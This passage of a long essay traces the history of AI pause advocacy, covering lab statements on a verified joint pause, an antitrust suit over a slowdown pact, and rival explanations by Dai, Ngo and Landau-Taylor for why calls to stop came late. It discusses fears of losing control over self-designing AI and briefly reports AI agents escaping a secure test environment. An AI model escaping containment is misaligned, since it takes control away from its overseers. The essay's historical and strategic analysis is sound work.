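Bensinger and Alexander both withdrew part of what they had said. Bensinger apologised for seeming to condemn everyone at Open Philanthropy, and accepted that many of its staff had very reasonable views. He called his description of the group sloppy and regretted mixing sarcasm into his summary of other people's beliefs. He kept his wider criticism of the movement's culture, but was unsure how to divide the blame for it. Alexander took back the claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists, and said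 his complaint was really about PauseAI, Bensinger and perhaps Yudkowsky. He also agreed that Amodei did not consider an AI takeover very plausible, though he believed Amodei saw a high risk of permanent dictatorship. That may explain why Amodei suggested a 10–25% chance of catastrophe in 2023, even though Shlegeris estimated that Amodei put the danger from misaligned AI below 5%.

A reader objected that Shlegeris had defended the wrong people. The researchers he named, including Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, no longer worked at the funder. The reader guessed that Bensinger's description was fairly accurate for the people who now ran it and for Anthropic's leaders. In December 2025, Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction between what a funder's staff believe and what guides its spending.

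The withdrawals removed most of the accusations of bad faith, but people still disagreed about the facts. Shlegeris thought that those who did not call the situation hopeless were saying what they believed. If he was right, more candour would not have ended the disagreement.

### Labs that would stop if the others did

In April 2026 Katja Grace returned to the claim that coordination is impossible. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), she noted that Altman, Musk, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all said AI posed a huge and imminent risk, yet all seemed to be giving in to the arms race. She asked what was stopping four such rich, powerful and clever people from agreeing to pause. One of them had been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. They would also need China's leader to agree, but she wondered whether any of them had tried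 to talk to him, and whether he wanted to endanger his own country any more than they did.

Her essay lists questions without showing that they are easy to answer. But in it she asks the people who call coordination impossible to name the obstacle, and two months later one of the four companies, Anthropic, named one. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote *When AI builds itself* (2026) for the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside the company. They reported that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, now wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although they warned that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. They worried that AI might eventually design its own successors, and that people might then lose control of it.

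The institute wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. It added that if there were reliable ways to check on everyone, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Stop The AI Race had demanded something close to this outside Anthropic's offices that March, but the protesters wanted a commitment. The company stated only what it expected to do if there were a verification system, which does not yet exist.

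Anthropic explained why a verified joint pause would be hard to arrange. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many harmless uses, and anyone who secretly continued while the others paused might take the lead. Negotiators would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have verified arms treaties before, but they needed decades to develop the methods and build trust. One lab could pause alone immediately, but the institute thought this would achieve much less because it would mostly change which company was in front.

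These are real answers to Grace, though they are better reasons to start work on verification than to give up on coordination. The institute promised to research it and to organise talks with governments and other labs.

American antitrust law was also an obstacle. It exists partly to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back what they sell, and a pause is such an agreement, whatever the motive. Lawfare observed that a market leader was now saying publicly that it would halt its most lucrative products if its competitors did too.

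The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that the essay came days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in safety was not enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, which suggests Grace was right to think such people could move quickly when they wanted to.

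On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs, who want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes the subscriptions worth less. They trace the agreement to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

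The suit may fail, since four executives can praise the same idea on the same day without agreeing to do anything. But Amodei had foreseen the difficulty, writing in his essay that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Huamani reported that President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

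*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' own public statements. In 2023, Leahy and Gabe urged lab leaders to say openly that AI development should stop. Any executive who says this today has to consider whether a court will treat it as evidence of a conspiracy.

The plaintiffs say they don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. In their view, a lab may legally pause alone, which Anthropic thinks achieves little, but may not agree with its competitors to pause together. Labs do sometimes pause alone. A week after publishing *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time because its AI agents had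 again escaped from a secure test environment.

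## How do historians of the movement explain the shift?

Most people who have written about why calls for an AI pause came so late were involved in the events themselves. Wei Dai blames poor strategic thinking, including MIRI's. Richard Ngo blames a habit of accepting almost any argument for working with the labs, and Ben Landau-Taylor thinks the movement created the race it later wanted to stop. They explain fairly well why the AI safety community was quiet for twenty years, but less well why that changed in 2022.

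### Who has written the history

There seems to be no academic history of pause advocacy. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, surveyed six years of political organising by people who work in AI, but the paper came out two years before lc wrote the first widely read argument for stopping. Belfield thought the organising had succeeded because these people shared a culture and because employers were competing for a small supply of them. That suggests AI researchers could have pushed for a slower pace by 2020 if enough of them had wanted one.

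*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a scholarly work about evaluating AI, only briefly discusses the public letters of 2023. It counts the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction among "the Pause letters", although signing that statement did not commit anyone to a pause.

The remaining accounts come from participants, who each have something at stake. Dai and Landau-Taylor both tell a story in which they were right at the time. Dai began arguing against MIRI's plans in 2004, and in 2025 he wrote that he was reopening his old debates with Yudkowsky "to right the historical wrongs", a joke that may have been partly serious. Landau-Taylor says he warned the movement's leaders in 2013.

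Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives an account of the shift in which he was wrong, so it is less likely to be self-flattering. But he also wants readers to support the kind of research he now prefers. In *ricraz's Shortform*, he wrote that he had sold some of his OpenAI shares for the first time and given away about $360,000 of his own money. The shares may make it easier for him to criticise the field, but they also mean he profited from a company he criticises.

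The journalists Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby interviewed several of the people involved, but their books are mainly about OpenAI and DeepMind, not the pause movement.

### Was the field really united?

Dai starts from the premise that for about twenty years, until "Death with Dignity" in April 2022, nearly everyone in AI safety followed the same strategy: try to build a safe superintelligence and "don't bother trying to coordinate a pause". He found it strange that so many people had agreed and that nobody had remarked on it. Apart from his own posts, the closest he found to an exception was Brian Tomasik's 2013 essay on international cooperation. He did not fully trust this result, because he was unsure which words to search for and some old pages may have disappeared from the web. But another LessWrong user had looked into the same question in January 2025 and found nothing earlier than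 Yudkowsky's anonymous questioner of 2021.

There were proposals for restraint, including those in Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2013 survey, but most came from outsiders. Dai is therefore roughly right about what the community tried to do. But some of its members had read such proposals and rejected them, so the community had not simply overlooked the idea of stopping AI.

Philosophers in the field had argued that a very long delay could be worthwhile. About twenty years before the 2023 campaign, Nick Bostrom calculated that a delay of more than ten million years could be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If humanity could last a billion years, one extra percentage point of survival probability is worth ten million years of that future, and a delay of a few decades is negligible by comparison. Toby Ord later proposed a "long reflection" before humanity took irreversible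 steps such as building AGI. Neither argument led to a campaign to make anyone stop, since people could value delay enormously and still see no way to achieve it.

Dai's own posts are the best counterexample to his claim. In an old proposal that one of his critics quotes, he suggested producing more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection, and "attempting to delay all significant AI efforts" until they had grown up to work on the problem. Children take about twenty years to grow up, so he was proposing a slowdown lasting decades. In 2025, Dai wrote that he had believed for twelve years that people should try to pause or slow down AI to buy time. He left his own posts out when he looked for exceptions, which makes the field look slightly more uniform than it was.

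### Was it bad strategy?

Dai thinks people, including those at MIRI, are terrible at strategy. In *Relitigating the race to build Friendly AI* (2025), he argued that MIRI's plan around 2013, to build a Friendly AI that would change the world, was bad even given what people knew then. The usual defence is that alignment might have proved easy, and nobody could rule that out without trying.

Dai answered that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy. A small team working quickly and in secret could overlook what he calls "illegible safety problems", dangers it did not know how to recognise. It would also have to settle deep ethical questions on its own. The plan would put a few people in a position to seize enormous power, and expose the whole world to a risk most people had not accepted. Dai compared the team's safety checks with those in cryptography, where researchers everywhere can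 read a security proof and have good reasons to look for mistakes. Even there, some widely used systems have turned out to be insecure years later because a proof relied on a false assumption.

He also claimed that MIRI's plan made it very hard for people who wanted to stop AI to attract attention and resources. A reader who found this plausible asked him for examples. Tomasik may be an example, since he ranked MIRI's research above the international cooperation he was writing about. It is harder to find anyone who tried to organise a pause before 2022 and failed because the funding had gone to MIRI.

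One respondent, who described his comment as three-quarters his honest opinion and a quarter devil's advocacy, thought Dai had mixed up Yudkowsky's decision to try to build a Friendly AI with his decision to talk loudly about superintelligence. The respondent doubted that the attempt to build one had done much to speed up the race, because Demis Hassabis probably expected MIRI to fail. He thought the talk had probably brought powerful AI closer, but had also created the field of alignment. He added that in 2004 Dai himself had wanted MIRI to put more resources into publicising the dangers.

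Another respondent believed that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, it might be right to build a safe one first. Dai replied that he would be more forgiving if MIRI, while pursuing its plan, had said that nobody should build AGI. He could not remember it saying so, and a couple of AI models he asked could not find an example. Yudkowsky had come close in 2008, when he said that never building a hostile AI was good advice, but that not everyone would take it.

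When someone asked Dai what preparing for a pause could have meant before there was a race, he said the early field could have admitted that alignment might fail, discouraged plans for one group to act alone, studied politics and social movements, and persuaded famous researchers to warn the public sooner. It could also have gathered money and built institutions. Depending on how that went, it could then have sought a ban, supported a single international project, or waited for a race and opposed it from a strong position. The questioner replied that the field had done much of this. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had discussed coordination, and MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had recruited prominent scientists such as Stuart Russell.

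Poor strategic thinking could explain almost any mistake, which makes it hard to test as a cause of this one. It also does not explain why the silence ended in 2022, because people's strategic thinking did not suddenly improve that spring. And the explanation holds only if there was a mistake. One of Dai's readers had thought since the early 1990s that a usefully long pause was not feasible, and still thought so. If that reader is right, the early field judged feasibility correctly, even if the alternative it chose was bad.

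### Three assumptions about AI

Another reader thought the early field's agreement was less mysterious than Dai made it sound, because most people in it assumed that computing power would not be a bottleneck, takeoff would be fast, and publicity was dangerous. The reader thought these assumptions had mostly kept people from considering a pause at all, and that few had consciously used them as arguments against one.

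Modern proposals for a halt usually depend on controlling chips and data centres. If anyone could build AGI on ordinary computers, governments would have to monitor everyone's computer to enforce a halt. Another respondent said that if AGI were as easy to build as a drug cartel, humanity would have no hope of preventing it and could only make sure that somebody good built it first.

A fast takeoff would leave no time for a campaign. The public became alarmed after ChatGPT because people could talk to an AI for years before anyone had built a superintelligence. In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Yudkowsky had argued that no event would make people agree in time that AGI was close.

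People in the AI safety community worried that publicity could attract others who wanted to build AGI, or spread ideas that would help them. Partly for this reason, MIRI stopped publishing most of its research by default in 2018. One commenter thought that the founding of OpenAI had shown how badly people react to hearing about superintelligence, and that the community had been right to keep fairly quiet.

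Dai answered that Paul Christiano, a prominent figure on LessWrong, held none of these beliefs. Many other safety researchers, including people at DeepMind and OpenAI, moved towards Christiano's views as machine learning improved in the 2010s. But no significant movement for a pause appeared until 2022.

This reply is strong, especially on takeoff. Christiano and Holden Karnofsky expected gradual progress but preferred conditional promises, while Yudkowsky, who worried much more about sudden jumps, called for an indefinite worldwide halt. If a belief in fast takeoff had been the main obstacle to supporting a halt, people who expected gradual progress should have been the first to support one.

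The assumption about computing power holds up better. Once the best models needed thousands of specialised chips, a halt seemed to require monitoring only a few large data centres rather than everyone. But this change does not explain lc's April 2022 post, which relied instead on talented researchers being scarce.

People at the time raised somewhat different objections. Those that Scott Alexander gave and Katja Grace discussed in her essay for AI Impacts were mainly about arms races and the difficulty of cooperation. Both may rest on the assumption about computing power, because if AI needed little of it, there would be more rivals and more people to persuade.

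### Ngo's account

Ngo's 2026 series, *What just happened?*, starts from the community's stated plan to make alignment research advance faster than AI capabilities. He thinks its members mostly achieved the opposite and helped build the leading labs in the process. He argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they say they want, a pattern he calls "pessimization", should not have great power. He does not claim to know whether speeding up AI was bad for the world.

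He thinks this happened because people judged each decision by comparing its results with what would have happened otherwise. Since nobody knows that, researchers who wanted to join a lab could always imagine that their absence would make things worse. Their colleagues gave them the benefit of the doubt because the community valued charity and feared criticising powerful people.

Ngo compares this to an investor who believes the stock market is in a bubble but plans to sell before it bursts. Some of these investors may get the timing right, but their money still makes the bubble bigger.

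Ngo found that people applied the same reasoning to nearly everything that limits AI progress. They argued for faster progress in algorithms, more investment and larger models, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back. Safety advocates in Washington worked to get visas for foreign AI researchers. Several people in AI policy told him they were considering starting a European AI project because they liked European values.

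Some of Ngo's evidence is weaker. People at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's usual reinforcement learning. But safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all built large language models and then trained them by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the safety argument was insincere. However, those researchers could have believed that adding some reinforcement learning to a model that had learned from human writing was safer than training an agent by reinforcement learning from the start.

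The discussion of inevitability in Ngo's series best explains why people rejected a pause. People who are sure that something will happen anyway feel free to help it along, and may make it happen much faster. Ngo's main example is Sam Altman's email to Elon Musk proposing what became OpenAI. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. One reader thought Ngo was too kind in calling this a mistake, and that Altman was an ambitious man taking an opportunity. In either case, Altman had considered and dismissed the idea of stopping AI before he helped to found OpenAI.

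### What Ngo's critics replied

One critic offered the simpler explanation that improving AI's capabilities was much easier than aligning it, especially while models were weak, and that anyone who drew attention to AGI was bound to inspire some people to build it. If so, the community's poor record does not show that it made a mistake, because it may have had no better option. Another reader asked what the balance between safety and capabilities would have been if nobody had worked on alignment.

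This reply explains the acceleration without assuming that anyone deceived themselves, but it doesn't explain the silence about a pause. Researchers who knew that their field sped up AI more easily than it made AI safe had an extra reason to consider stopping. To explain why they didn't, the critic would also need to show that they thought a pause was impossible or that something discouraged them from suggesting one.

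Other readers thought the world was better off with Anthropic because the company had done more alignment research than whichever lab would otherwise have taken its place. Ngo feared that such reasoning could become circular. He imagined Anthropic deciding that it was too altruistic to lose ground to its rivals, and so should not give up much to support a pause.

Another objection was that fixed rules are no safer than calculations about consequences, because people can choose whichever rules suit them. For instance, someone could decide that integrity forbids lying but allows them to work on more powerful AI. A reader who sided with Ngo answered that people find a rule hard to drop once their community has adopted it, whereas evidence about consequences changes constantly and always gives them an excuse to change their minds.

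Readers also discussed how money affects people's beliefs. A researcher at ACS, a small group that had kept some of its ideas for improving language models to itself, thought hardly anyone decides to help kill everyone for money. In the researcher's view, people's beliefs gradually shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, and intelligent people just find more sophisticated justifications. Another researcher said he could very likely earn ten times as much by making AI more capable, but cared far more about not dying. His example suggests that people can resist the pressure, though the ACS researcher doubted that most could do so for years.

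Fear of a backlash extended beyond the labs. At the end of 2021, two researchers published a paper criticising the study of existential risk. One of them wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish it and whether funders would stop supporting them. Their experience supports Ngo's view that the community found criticism difficult, although their paper was not about slowing AI.

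Even when people spoke up, it did not always help. A reader of documents from Musk's lawsuit against Altman found that Hassabis had challenged Musk over OpenAI's plans for openness, citing Scott Alexander's 2015 essay. So at least one of OpenAI's founders had encountered the best-known argument against the company's approach, and OpenAI carried on. More public criticism might have discouraged recruits and donors, but it might not have changed the founders' minds.

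Dai criticized Ngo for blaming Open Philanthropy and the labs while passing over MIRI's plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating the extent to which MIRI intended to build it. He also thought the plan would have done little harm if it failed, because its first step was to understand how intelligent agents work. Dai cited a former employee, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and had told him that the institute was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI.

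Ngo had not shown the series to most of the people it names, and he invited corrections. He has made at least one correction: after seeing further evidence, he withdrew his accusation that Dario Amodei had been unwilling to hold back OpenAI's research on scaling laws, which showed how models improve with more computing power.

### Did the movement create the race?

Landau-Taylor argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that the movement had inspired people to build superintelligence by telling them it was possible and enormously powerful. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) had made much the same argument seven months earlier.

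Landau-Taylor traces the process through people and money. DeepMind got early funding from Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, both donors to MIRI. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. From 2015, the leaders of the labs spoke and recruited at effective altruist conferences, and he thinks the movement supplied a substantial share of the labs' best researchers. He says prominent members of the movement began to criticise the labs publicly only in 2022.

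He also says that in 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why their publicity would not encourage people to build AI faster. Both knew the argument and thought it entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. He is recalling private conversations from more than ten years earlier, but his account fits the written record, since Tomasik worried that same year that talking about an arms race might start one.

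His evidence shows that the movement helped the labs, but not that they needed the help. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, strengthens the evidence that the movement helped DeepMind. Mallaby interviewed Thiel and reports that Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years, that Yudkowsky's endorsement "meant a lot", and that DeepMind was the first company Yudkowsky had recommended. But Mallaby also writes that Luke Nosek, another partner in Thiel's firm, was the driving force behind the firm's investment.

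Mallaby says safety researchers played a large part in what followed. He calls the scaling that Amodei, Geoffrey Irving and Christiano favoured "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Ngo thinks this is only partly true, because Mallaby was writing about GPT-2, and Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling it up.

Mallaby also describes how Irving persuaded DeepMind to take language models seriously. Hassabis thought language alone was of limited use because a program that only reads has no experience of the world. Irving replied that human writing already contains what people have learned from that experience. He reproduced "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI, for his new colleagues. He also knew, but could not tell them, that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times larger than GPT-2.

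In *Empire of AI*, Hao describes how OpenAI used inevitability as a justification. Amodei told her that the company studied systems with some of AGI's difficulties so that it would be ready for "the bigger leagues". Hao points out that this makes sense only if AGI is coming whatever OpenAI does. She thinks it was not, because the huge models and the race that followed depended on OpenAI's rich backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

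Ngo disagrees, because computing power was getting cheaper and someone else could eventually have built large language models. He also thinks Hao often tries to score points against the technology industry. But her argument does not depend on OpenAI being the only possible source. If other companies would have taken even three or four years longer, a pause at OpenAI in 2018 would have provided much of the time that campaigners later asked for.

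Landau-Taylor draws the opposite lesson from the history. He expects that if campaigners convince the American government that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, it will fund AI for military purposes, as it has done with other powerful technologies. He also sees no reason to think a delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and would handle AI less well later. By late 2026 his prediction had not come true, since the leading labs were still companies, and the campaigners' hopes had not been met either.

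LessWrong readers objected that most people who want more time want it for technical research, which accumulates even when governments decline. One was less hopeful about the research too, and guessed that he would have about a 25% chance of success even with a hundred years to work on the problem. A reader of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that safety leaders had made poor decisions, but thought slower progress would let people learn from smaller accidents before a large one.

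Some readers praised Landau-Taylor's article as an outsider's view, but another pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that he had belonged to the wider rationalist community for some time. His history of the movement also supports a case against a pause, which he would probably make anyway because he doubts that superintelligence is close.

### The community's culture

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) gives the fullest scholarly account of how the community came to think alike. It covers the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The introduction follows an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on the dangers of AI, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads papers about making those models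 safer, which members of the community have posted on its forums.

This suggests how a strategy could last without anyone enforcing it. The student gets her reading, her career advice and probably her friends from people who have already accepted the plan to work with labs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for a code of research conduct, cites the study on the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation and the danger that everyone ends up thinking the same way.

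But the forums also helped people disagree. lc's post was popular on LessWrong, and the Effective Altruism Forum hosted the 2023 debate on a pause. Close networks can keep an idea out for years and then spread it quickly once a few respected members take it up. Ahmed and colleagues were not trying to explain the pause movement, and their account doesn't explain why those members changed their minds.

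*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, looks further back, drawing on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that the movement's ideas descend from eugenics through transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and several related philosophies. That genealogy, whatever its merits, cannot explain a change in 2022, because these influences were there from the start. It also doesn't explain why people with much the same intellectual background ended up on opposite sides, with Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt and Amodei running a lab.

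### Comparing the dates

These explanations imply different dates for when calls for a pause began. The table adds two simpler explanations from the movement's own documents: people still hoped to solve alignment, and they thought the public would not listen.

| Why there were so few calls | When calls should have begun | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People were bad at strategy | At no particular time | Open arguments multiplied in 2022 |
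| They assumed that AGI would need little computing power, takeoff would be fast and publicity was dangerous | Gradually from about 2016, as researchers dropped these beliefs | Researchers who dropped them mostly worked with the labs |
| Ties to the labs kept them quiet | When the ties weakened, or first among people without any | Outsiders did speak first, but the ties were still growing |
| There was no race to oppose | Soon after OpenAI began work in 2015 | Critics attacked the race in 2015 and 2017 without asking for a halt |
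| They still hoped to solve alignment | When leading researchers lost hope | lc's post appeared four days after "Death with Dignity" |
| They thought the public would not listen | After ChatGPT | The public campaign began within months, but lc's post was already seven months old |

Ngo's explanation fits the people who spoke first. lc was pseudonymous, Grace worked for an independent research group, and PauseAI's founder ran a software company. It fits the years before 2010 less well, because the field had no campaign for a pause even though there were no major AGI labs to offend. Yudkowsky's charge that Open Philanthropy's forecasts shaped the field has a similar problem, since people who forecast much shorter timelines did not call for a pause either.

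The loss of hope best fits the date of the first essays, but the four days between the two posts may be partly coincidence. lc had already been trying to persuade researchers to stop. Yudkowsky also seems to have lost hope much earlier. A LessWrong reader recalls an interview in which he said "I did my crying in 2015", and takes it to mean that he gave up around the time OpenAI began. If so, he waited more than seven years before publicly calling for a halt. Despair about alignment may have been necessary for him to change strategy, but he also had to believe that politics might work. He said he found some hope of that only when outsiders reacted sensibly in 2023.

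The early field was probably less foolish than it looks in hindsight. People in 2013 had to guess whether the most capable models would need huge numbers of specialised chips, and whether the public could become alarmed about AI before it was superintelligent. Both are now widely known to be true. One LessWrong reader who had trusted Yudkowsky's judgement on the second point later concluded that this judgement was wrong.

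Memories of the field's early aims have also faded. Dai first described MIRI's plan as building an AI "to take over the world", then softened the phrase after other users objected. A former MIRI researcher found an old passage confirming that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or a group like it, creating the Friendly AI. Dai remarked that everybody on LessWrong had known this twelve years earlier.

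Nobody can say with much confidence how much difference a better strategy would have made. One reader who agreed with many of Dai's criticisms guessed that if MIRI had worked harder on governance, the 2025 statement on superintelligence might have come a year or two sooner.
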